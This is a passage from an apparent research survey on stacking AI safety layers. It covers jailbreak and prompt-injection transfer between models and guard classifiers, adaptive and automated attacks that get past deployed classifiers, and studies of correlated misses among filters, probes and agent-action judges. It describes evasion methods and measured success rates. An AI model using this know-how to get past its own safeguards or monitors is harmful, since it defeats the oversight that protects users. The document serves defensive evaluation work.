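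A two-stage check works differently from two guards that can each block a request. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, independently. If either can block, the pair misses 1% of harmful requests and refuses almost 4% of harmless ones. If the second checks only what the first flags and makes the final decision, the pair misses 19% but refuses only 0.04%. The first stage must therefore miss very little. Anthropic set its first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. This was practical because a flag at that stage sends the exchange to a second check instead of refusing it.

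In the final system, the second decision also combines the probe and classifier scores. This worked better on stored attacks than combining two text classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated.

Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak for the last two systems, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Davies and colleagues later got past both Anthropic's deployed classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier with a fully automated attack. The attack triggered so many flags that they recommend monitoring for patterns across many requests. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this attack evaded the deployed exchange classifier in 92% to 100% of tests, while most of the other attacks they tried had almost no success.

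### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

The 0% and 71% that McKenzie and colleagues reported on ClearHarm are results for the same pipeline. A team that ran only the published attacks would have found only the 0%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers of defences routinely make this mistake.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks they adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to turn it against its user. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, which trains the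 model to resist planted instructions, the success rate was 2% on a fixed test set and 96% with adapted attacks.

Testing a defence on a fixed set of attack prompts overstates its strength for two reasons. Developers often use known attacks to design or train the defence, so a test made of similar attacks mostly measures whether the defence has learned them. The prompts also predate the defence, so they don't target its particular weaknesses, whereas someone who wants a harmful answer will keep changing the prompt until it works.

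Four of the 12 defences were separate filters of the kind companies put around a model. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. It succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the small guard that had recognised text in cipher. Many of the successful prompts looked like routine office instructions, and a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

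Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more detectors does not solve the problem, because their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. They have less evidence for this conclusion than for their results on single defences, since most of their experiments attacked each defence in isolation. They still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

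Their attacker also had generous conditions. After each attempt on a filter, the automated attack received the filter's decision and confidence score, which is more than Opus 4 disclosed. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately set no tight limit on computing, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of security, but a company also needs to know how long a break takes. A system that takes an expert 30 hours to break is much better than one that takes a minute, and attacks on both could have a success rate above 90%. The Anthropic tests are more informative about this because they recorded hours and attempts.

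Nasr and colleagues ran an attack contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would have beaten the program. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to keep hiring human testers and to tell them exactly how the defences work. Companies can do this and still follow McKenzie and colleagues' advice to disclose little to users, by briefing testers fully while giving the public a uniform refusal.

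### Which layers a request meets

A whole-product test can also mislead when one control interferes with the test of another. Maiorano (2026) examined this in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* by adding a typical application's defences in groups. The targets were four small programs that imitated a chatbot's interface but contained no language model. The first had no defences. The second had a filter for phrases common in jailbreaks. The third had only limits on answer length, choice of model and requests per second. The fourth had the filter and the limits, required a login to use the tools, and had software that removed passwords and personal data.

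Maiorano ran 17 kinds of probe against each and counted the security problems they revealed:

| Problem | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

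A second test showed how little of the seemingly perfect full stack applied to any one request. Maiorano sent the chat function 60 attack prompts and 300 rewordings by a language model, slowly enough to stay under the rate limit. The phrase filter, which had eliminated every jailbreak in the first test, blocked only 4 of 20 jailbreak prompts and 5 of their 100 rewordings. It blocked 2 of 8 attempts to extract the system prompt and none of their 40 rewordings.

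The full stack blocked the same number of prompts as the phrase filter alone. The login protected the tools, which these prompts never reached, and the data-removal software edited answers without refusing any, so the phrase filter was the only layer on the chat route that could recognise an attack. When Maiorano had earlier sent the prompts at full speed, the rate limit rejected rapid requests whatever they contained, which made the stack appear to block 98% to 100% of them.

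Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full stack and got the same block rates. This is only weak evidence that Gemini's built-in refusal added nothing, because the test counted a refusal only if the reply contained a particular stock phrase or came with an error code. It could have missed any refusal worded differently. The prompts were also so few, and the targets so simple, that the percentages are a poor guide to real products.

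The nine leaks of sensitive information in the first test disappeared when Maiorano added usage limits, although none of those limits checks for leaks. The probe needed several requests in quick succession, and the rate limit stopped it before the leak occurred. A company that later raised that limit for paying customers would bring the leaks back without changing anything it regarded as protection against them.

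## Studies of whether a jailbreak for one model works on another

If most jailbreaks that beat one safety layer also beat a second, the layers share a weakness and the second adds little protection. If few do, the attacker needs a different attack for each layer. The attacker may still combine those attacks in one prompt or practise on a stand-in, as McKenzie and colleagues did when they reached a 33% success rate on their real target.

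The transfer rate is the share of prompts beating A that also beat B. In the earlier example of two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, with a phi of 0.3, the transfer rate is 37%. This points to a shared weakness only because B misses just 10% overall. If B missed 37% of all harmful requests, the same transfer rate would mean that the two layers' errors were unrelated. Without B's overall miss rate, a high transfer rate may only mean that B is weak.

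Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attack text found by automatic search on open models could also jailbreak closed commercial ones. One of the colleagues, Matt Fredrikson, now runs Gray Swan AI, which holds public contests in breaking AI systems. CyberScoop's September 2026 interview with him, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, covers jailbreaks found on small open models that worked directly on leading commercial systems. The interview's summary doesn't name a study, but the description fits the 2023 paper.

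Later work suggests that jailbreaks transfer between models less dependably. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that existing attacks often transfer poorly to well-protected commercial models because they depend too much on the model they were made for. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on the open model Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 24% to 50% of the time on four small Llama models. They succeeded less often on Google's Gemini models and least often on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems.

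*JailBound* could not distinguish resistance due to the commercial models' own training from resistance due to the safeguards around them. Many studies have this problem because they do not separate three kinds of transfer: between main models, between guard models, and from a main model to the guard in front of it. Most of the evidence concerns main models.

### Contest attacks replayed on other models

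Public contests produce thousands of working attacks that researchers can try on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. When the organisers tried the successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on models that were harder to break transferred best. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tended to have similar weaknesses.

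*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures from a later contest. The 464 participants tried to make AI agents do something harmful without telling the user, using prompt injection rather than jailbreaks in the strict sense. They succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, all since superseded. The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two others.

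The replayed attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Success also depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (a repeat) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
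| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Differences in attack strength and model resistance alone could produce much of this pattern. If an attack worked whenever its strength exceeded a model's resistance, any attack that beat the most resistant model would also beat all the others, while most attacks that beat the weakest would fail elsewhere. Two such models would work poorly as paired safety layers, because the weaker one would catch nothing that the more resistant one missed.

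The real results are less extreme. Attacks that had beaten Opus failed on the other models 19% to 56% of the time, so a weaker model might still have stopped some of them. But attacks often fail even when repeated on the same model, so chance probably accounts for some of these failures. The Opus figures also come from only 44 attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. In a parallel from image recognition, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested 36 image classifiers in *Defense That Attacks* and found that attacks developed on classifiers trained to resist attack transferred better than those developed on ordinary classifiers.

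Contests may also exaggerate transfer. Participants could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against another, so the collection contains attacks that people had already selected for working widely. One participant submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Transfer was much lower in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026). Researchers replayed 62 successful attacks word for word, three times on each of three models. The attacks worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% on the other models. Transfer again depended on direction. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials on Gemini, while those that had beaten Gemini succeeded in 6 of 114 trials on GPT-5.4.

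Models can share a weakness even when few attacks transfer between them. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models that handled payments. Only 10 single-message attacks and 73 longer ones got an unpermitted payment out of any model, and none beat more than five models. The published counts imply that an attack that had beaten one model had about a 9% chance of beating any particular other model, compared with less than 0.5% for the average attack. Eckhardt and Lee's theorem predicts such a gap whenever some attacks are stronger than others, even if the models have nothing else in common.

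*APort Vault* concludes that a company could probably escape a known attack by switching models, but would gain no general protection. That seems right, and it also applies to adding a second model. A second model may stop most attacks already in circulation but add only a little work for someone writing a new one.

### Weak targets and easy requests

A prompt may work on two models because neither is hard to jailbreak. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) illustrates transfer with a jailbreak made for Llama 3 70B that also drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125m. OPT-125m is a very small model from 2022 that had no safety training, so its answer is little evidence that the two models share a weakness.

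Similar doubts apply to *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), which transfers the choice of jailbreak rather than a finished prompt. A program learned which jailbreaks to use by practicing on Llama 3.3 70B, and its choices succeeded 83% to 91% of the time on five smaller models. Measuring how much the practice helped would require comparing these figures with the success rate of jailbreaks chosen without it.

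OpenAI trained an attacking model against its newer models and replayed some of the resulting attacks on older ones. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. If a company keeps an old model as a fallback, attacks on its new model may therefore work even better on the old one.

Researchers can measure each target's strength separately by searching for new attacks on it instead of replaying old ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ran the same search on several models, looking for jailbreaks that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Replayed attacks therefore probably fail on the strongest products partly because those products resist jailbreaks in general, and not only because the attacks were made for other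 models.

A failed search for jailbreaks doesn't prove that a model is secure. The American think tank CNAS (2026) reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

An attack that works on one model can make another refuse more often. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attack method learned on one model succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1, but on Llama 4 it raised the refusal rate from 19.2% to 30.1%. Differences in attack strength and overall model resistance can't explain that result, so models must also differ in the kinds of attack they resist.

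### Shared training and similar internal representations

Two models may have the same weaknesses because they learned from the same text, had the same safety training or derive from the same original model. Commercial models usually differ in all three at once. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 150 small models to separate the effects of some of these factors.

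Chang and colleagues pretrained three models separately on each of 25 collections of text. They then safety-trained two copies of each model in the same way, except for the order of the examples. Every finished model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Among the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, the last column below gives the share that the other model also failed to refuse that often.

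| What the two models share | Correlation of results across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither text nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a pretraining run mattered far more than sharing the pretraining text for whether the same jailbreaks worked on two models. The choice of text explained about half the variation in how often models gave way, but it had little effect on which prompts succeeded. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs trained on the same text in separate runs.

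Even models that shared neither text nor run agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.779. One reason is that some requests are easy to get any model to answer and some templates work on nearly everything. Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,212 prompts that combined 300 harmful requests with the 91 templates. For each model, they estimated how hard each request was to refuse and how strong each template was, and subtracted both effects. The gap in correlation between pairs from the same run and pairs that shared only the text then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the pairs that shared only the text must have correlated at about 0.48 or less. Much of the agreement between separately trained models therefore came from easy requests and strong templates. The common safety training may account for some of the rest.

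The largest of these models had one billion parameters, so the result may not hold for commercial models many times that size. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but an audit lowered that to 28%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, models from the same run still agreed more than others, though by somewhat less than the judge's labels indicated.

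Similar internal representations (the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt) may explain some of the transfer between model families. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. Two models counted as similar if these lists overlapped a lot. The measure uses no harmful text, so it doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

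The researchers then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Transfer was never weak between very similar models. It varied widely between less similar models, so a low similarity score did not guarantee that two models would fail differently. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

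Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by making pairs of models more alike. They trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, using none of its answers to harmful ones. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator transferred better to the model it imitated after this training.

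This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't isolate representations as the cause. Imitation also changes a model's style and abilities, and it can change which jailbreaks count as strong on the imitator. The transfer score is based only on those jailbreaks.

The two studies are compatible if models share some broad weaknesses and each pretraining run adds others of its own. Models trained on similar text may represent many prompts alike, which would explain the shared weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies attacks that use the second kind, in which an attacker prepares jailbreaks on a public pretrained model and uses them on versions that companies have trained further. Its proposed defence targets the representations these versions inherit, and it reduced transfer more than the existing defences it was compared with.

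A company choosing safety layers usually can't measure the internal representations of its suppliers' models, but it can compare how the models behave. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers by the similarity of their written answers. They studied how defences, rather than attacks, transfer between models. A defence tuned on the model with the most similar behaviour worked 4.1% better than one tuned on a model from the same provider. This small advantage suggests that buying from two vendors is only a rough way to get models that behave differently.

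### From one guard model to another

An attack that works on one guard model can fail almost entirely on others. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested four image guards with tiny alterations meant to make them flag safe images as unsafe. The alterations fooled the guard they were made for 76% to 86% of the time, but fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The guards convert images into numbers in different ways, and each alteration exploited the details of one method.

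A system that blocked an image only when two such guards both flagged it would avoid nearly all of these false alarms. If either guard could block an image alone, an attacker could cause false refusals by fooling the easier one. The low transfer rate may not apply to text, because a jailbreak in ordinary words can't be tailored so finely to one model.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested whether altered texts that fooled four small toxicity classifiers would also fool Llama Guard 2. On comments from the Jigsaw dataset, only 1.8% to 3.1% of the attacks transferred. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Llama Guard flagged only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before anyone altered them, as its rules don't cover ordinary rudeness. The study counted a transfer only when Llama Guard had classified the original correctly, so few toxic comments were left for an attack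 to change.

On ToxiGen, a dataset of hate speech against demographic groups, Llama Guard's rules matched the classifiers' rules better. There, 8% to 15% of the attacks transferred, or 31% to 42% when counting only the toxic texts. A mismatch in rules can therefore make two guards seem to complement each other when one of them isn't designed to detect the harm being tested.

Knowledge gained from one guard can help an attacker against another even when a finished attack doesn't transfer. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) found that learning which words influenced an open guard's decisions made several kinds of attack on closed guards more effective. A low transfer rate for fixed prompts may therefore underestimate what an attacker gains from practising on a public guard. In the seven-layer study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, by contrast, high transfer mostly indicated that several layers left the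 attacker's task unchanged.

### From a main model to the guard in front of it

Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers because they think built-in refusal suffers from weaknesses in the main model's representations. If Chang and colleagues' finding extends to these classifiers, or guards, a guard built from the same pretrained model as the main model would be more likely to share those weaknesses. This could happen when Llama Guard, which is built from Llama models, protects a Llama model, or when ShieldGemma, which is built from Gemma models, protects a Gemma model. However, Chang and colleagues tested only models that answer requests, not guards, which judge them.

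Some attacks made for main models often get past guards too. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested two versions of Llama Guard and two OpenAI moderation services with attack prompts made for several open models. The prompts made for Llama 3.1 8B got past the guards about 82% of the time on average. Some of those misses may not be due to the attack, since guards also miss plainly worded harmful requests, as Llama Guard did in Geh and colleagues' tests.

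How often a jailbreak gets past a guard depends heavily on the type of attack. Wang and colleagues tried nine attacks on Vicuna-13B, an older open model with weak safety training, with different guards in front of it. On average, 80% of the attack prompts got past Llama Guard and 35% got past WildGuard, but the figure for WildGuard ranged from 1% for one attack to 95% for another. With Llama Guard checking prompts, the attacks obtained harmful answers 51% of the time, so some prompts that got past the guard still failed to produce a harmful answer.

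*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes using jailbreak transfer for defense. A small model would answer each prompt first, and an unsafe answer would serve as a warning before the main model replied. This needs jailbreaks for the large model to work on the small one too, whereas an ordinary second layer works best when jailbreaks for the first don't transfer to it.

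The strongest deployed guards seem to need separate attacks. Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak, found by people, to overcome the built-in refusals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so their automated search only had to get past each company's classifier. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, jailbreaks for the main models are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

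The classifier attacks did transfer from one request to another. Davies and colleagues developed them on a small number of questions, and the attacks also worked on dangerous biology questions left out of the search, so each attack had to be found only once. The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's classifier, and about 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's. Those prices exclude months of research, and the companies had exempted the test accounts from bans that would probably have stopped an ordinary user.

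## Measurements of whether layers miss the same cases

To measure how much a second safety layer adds to a pipeline, researchers have to send the same harmful requests to both layers and count the ones that both miss. Replaying an attack on a second model only shows whether that attack transfers. Two studies from 2026 counted shared misses and got different results. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that most of the layers they put around a chat model did almost nothing against an adaptive attack. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that written rules and a language model missed mostly different dangerous actions by AI agents, whereas two language models missed many of the same ones.

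### Seven safeguards around one model

In a study posted in August 2026 and revised in November, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search looked for a jailbreak by repeatedly rewording the prompt, preferring versions the safeguard let through. The researchers ran a separate search against each safeguard and another against the unprotected model, and did the whole experiment three times. They set the filters' thresholds to block about 1% of an outside collection of ordinary instructions.

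| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success with this safeguard alone | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens | 74% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads the main model's internal numbers at an early stage | 75% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads them at a later stage | 73% | 26% |
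| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage the main model to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority, to answer or refuse | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Labels prompts and answers as allowed or not | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the attack success rate. The aggregator reduced it a little, and the other five safeguards left it about the same as with no safeguard. The type of attack explains some of these failures. In a separate test, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt that ended in a known string of odd-looking text, but none of the fluent prompts that the search produced.

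### Whether two safeguards fail on the same requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed first compared the safeguards by which of the 100 requests the attacker could get answered through each one. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which on its own looks like a strong shared weakness.

They then applied the same measure to three runs of attacks on the unprotected model. The average phi between pairs of runs was 0.620, even though there were no safeguards to share a weakness. The runs agreed because Vicuna is easy to attack on some requests and hard to attack on others. The phi for the most correlated pair of safeguards was only 0.026 above this average, while the three estimates behind the average differed from each other by as much as 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness separate from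 the model's.

It doesn't show that the layers fail independently either. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily the unprotected model answered each request, the average phi fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for about 71% of the correlation. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in software, but here the difficulty lies mostly in the main model rather than in the layers around it.

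The guard model's phi coefficients with the other safeguards were only 0.01 to 0.11. This is weak evidence of diversity, because a layer that misses 3% of requests leaves very few misses to compare. The method therefore works less well on strong safeguards, which are the ones a company most needs to know about.

### Whether they fail on the same prompts

The attacker used different wordings of the same request against different safeguards, but the joint-miss formula applies to layers that judge identical text. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore took the final prompts from all eight searches in one run, 800 in total, and sent each one through every safeguard and to the unprotected model.

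Neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any of the 800 prompts, so the user received the unprotected model's answer each time. Their phi was now exactly 1 for that reason, although a phi of 1 would normally mean that two layers share every blind spot. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts and the middle probe blocked 30, so four of the seven layers changed almost nothing, while the guard model blocked 786.

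Comparing each layer with the unprotected model reveals inactive layers that a comparison between safeguards would hide. It also reveals layers that block many prompts but prevent few harmful answers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with Llama 2, an older model that refuses more readily, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. The harmful answers that got through were nearly the same as with no safeguard, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded, so choosing between the two layers by how many prompts they blocked would have favored the less useful one.

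### Attacking the assembled stack

A company might test each layer separately and estimate the strength of the whole stack by counting the requests on which every layer failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of direct attacks on the assembled stacks.

| Stack | Attack success predicted from separate tests | Attack success measured | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
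| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

With the guard model in the stack, success was too rare for a useful comparison. Without it, the six layers together did somewhat better than the best single layer, but by less than half as much as expected from the separate tests. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

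Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between layers, but chance probably also explains much of it. A request counts toward the prediction only if several separate searches all succeeded, and any search can fail through bad luck. If two searches against the unprotected model each succeeded 74% of the time, with a phi of 0.62, the joint-miss formula implies that both would succeed on only about 67% of requests. That is close to the predictions for the three pairs that exclude the aggregator, even though there were no layers to stop anything. An attacker facing the real stack needs only one successful search. Combining separate test results can therefore make a stack look safer than it is, even when its layers don't interact.

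### Why the stack refused so many harmless prompts

Interactions are much easier to see in the false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. When the seven set-ups were tested alone, 60 of these prompts were refused by at least one of them. If the refusals had been independent, the expected number would have been 81, so the layers tended to refuse the same prompts, which is good for users. But the assembled stack refused 83 prompts, including the same 60 and 23 that no set-up had refused alone.

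The extra refusals arise because some layers change what others receive. The refusal prompt makes the main model more cautious, and the aggregator gives the model altered copies of the question. Suppose a user asks a harmless question about household poisons. With only the refusal prompt, the model might still answer, and with only the aggregator, it might answer most of the altered copies. With both, it might refuse most of the copies, and the aggregator would then return a refusal. The probes can also react differently, because they read the model's internal numbers after another layer has changed the model's input. Tests of each layer alone can't reveal these refusals because they never combine the layers.

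On another set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the full stack refused 99.5% (398 of 400), while its members' combined refusals covered 90%. The stack refused too many harmless prompts to be usable. Compared with the guard model alone, it reduced attack success from 3% to 2% but raised refusals on the first set of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%.

### A second attacker and a second model

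The guard model, which had looked like the obvious layer to keep, provided little protection against another attacker that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried. This attacker, a language model that read each reply and rewrote its prompt in response, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model and 22% of the time with no safeguard. The original search had succeeded only 3% of the time against the guard model. The new attacker tried about 24 prompts per request, compared with about 720 for the original search, and was much less successful than the search against the unprotected model and six of the safeguards.

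The original search built its prompts from stock framing sentences, which the guard flagged as a jailbreak. The language model reworded the request itself until it looked harmless. A measured miss rate or correlation therefore depends on the attacker as well as the stack, and Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always reporting the attacker with the measurement.

The results with Llama 2 were less informative because the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests with no safeguard. The control phi varied between 0.17 and 0.50 across pairs of runs. The full stack gave no harmful answers in 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless prompt. The six-layer result did repeat, as separate tests of the layers predicted 1.3% attack success and the assembled stack allowed 6.3%, slightly more than its best layer alone.

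### Rules and model judges for agent actions

Yang tested five safety layers that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before the agent carries them out. The test contained 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 written rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, a Claude Haiku, a Claude Sonnet and a Claude Opus. Each layer judged the same actions separately, and no attacker adapted the actions to the layers.

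The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% (29) did. The correlation between their errors (phi) was about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and the Opus judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

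The difference makes sense because a rule misses any dangerous command whose wording it doesn't cover, even when the danger would be obvious to a reader. A language model can interpret unfamiliar wording, but it may wrongly predict what a command will do, and another language model may well make the same mistake.

Using judges from different companies did not help much. Yang later added a DeepSeek model, and its errors correlated with the other judges' errors about as strongly as the Claude models' errors did with each other.

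Yang detected no correlation between the errors of rules and judges, but this result has several limitations. The developers had tuned the rules on 300 of the test actions and patched them after failures on another 630. On the remaining 189, which came from areas such as cloud computing that the rules did not target, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. The contrast between rules and judges was clear when Yang combined all three collections, but the margins of error overlapped within each one. A planned statistical test also failed to establish that the rules and judges err independently.

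Every layer missed most of the cases in a collection from another research team. The rules' misses and the judges' misses were only about halfway between independence and complete overlap, although the judges' misses still overlapped more with each other than with the rules' misses.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses these results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers: how many independent layers, all equally good, would produce the joint miss rate actually observed. Let P be the joint miss rate and g the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The number n satisfies P = gⁿ, so

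n = ln P / ln g.

For the Haiku and Opus judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n = 2.96 / 2.25, or about 1.3. An independent second judge would have cut the first judge's misses by a factor of about 9.5. The actual second judge cut them by a factor of about 2, from 59 to 29, so it counts as about a third of a layer. The rules and the Opus judge together count as 2.06 layers.

Yang also repeated the calculations with a stricter definition, which counts an action as missed if a layer referred it to a human instead of blocking it. By this definition, pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, and the rules combined with any one judge were equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65.

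The measure can mislead when one layer is much weaker than the other. Yang tested a 50-pattern blocklist that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. Even if such a list caught nothing that a judge had missed, the formula would give the pair a value of 1.83 to 1.88, because the list's high miss rate raises g. Yang therefore reports this minimum beside each result. An unsafe stack can also have a high value. Two independent layers that each miss half of all dangerous actions count as two full layers, but together they still miss a quarter of the actions.

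### What an extra layer catches

A more direct measure is the number of remaining misses that a new layer catches. Under the stricter definition, the three Claude judges together missed 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of those 32, and the rules caught 28. The rules were the better addition even though GPT-5.5 missed fewer actions when tested alone.

Improving one layer can also add nothing to what the layers catch together. Yang added a pack of cloud computing rules, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The pack caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. Nearly all the improvement occurred on a set of 189 actions, and all four judges had already caught every dangerous action in that set that the pack newly blocked.

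This shows that a team can improve its own test result by a fifth without making the product any safer. A team that tunes its layer in isolation would not notice, because the evidence is in the other layers' records. But the finding comes from one rule pack and fewer than 20 extra catches, which is too little to conclude that new rules are generally redundant. New rules would also still matter to a company that used no judges.

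### Referrals without a reviewer

The layers in Yang's study could return "review" instead of allowing or blocking an action. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other layers. If a person stops every action sent for review, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of the dangerous actions, the lowest rate of any judge. If nobody responds and the action goes ahead, it misses 9.8%, only slightly better than the Opus judge's 10.9%, counted the same way.

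Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches, and counting them favoured GPT-5.5 each time. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of the 21 were referrals.

This is the hand-off mismatch from the pharmacy example, where the guard marked an answer "refer to pharmacist" and the software ignored it. A company can't work out a layer's miss rate from its verdicts alone, because the rate also depends on what happens after each verdict. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so the true miss rate for any real system is uncertain. The favourable count assumes that reviewers never approve a dangerous action.

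### A judge that changed during the test

Yang sent the actions to the judges in 112 batches and requested Claude Opus 5 for each, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. Twelve of the switches followed a refusal, which would fit the automatic fallback described earlier, but Yang makes no claim about the cause. In 36 batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name in each call's record.

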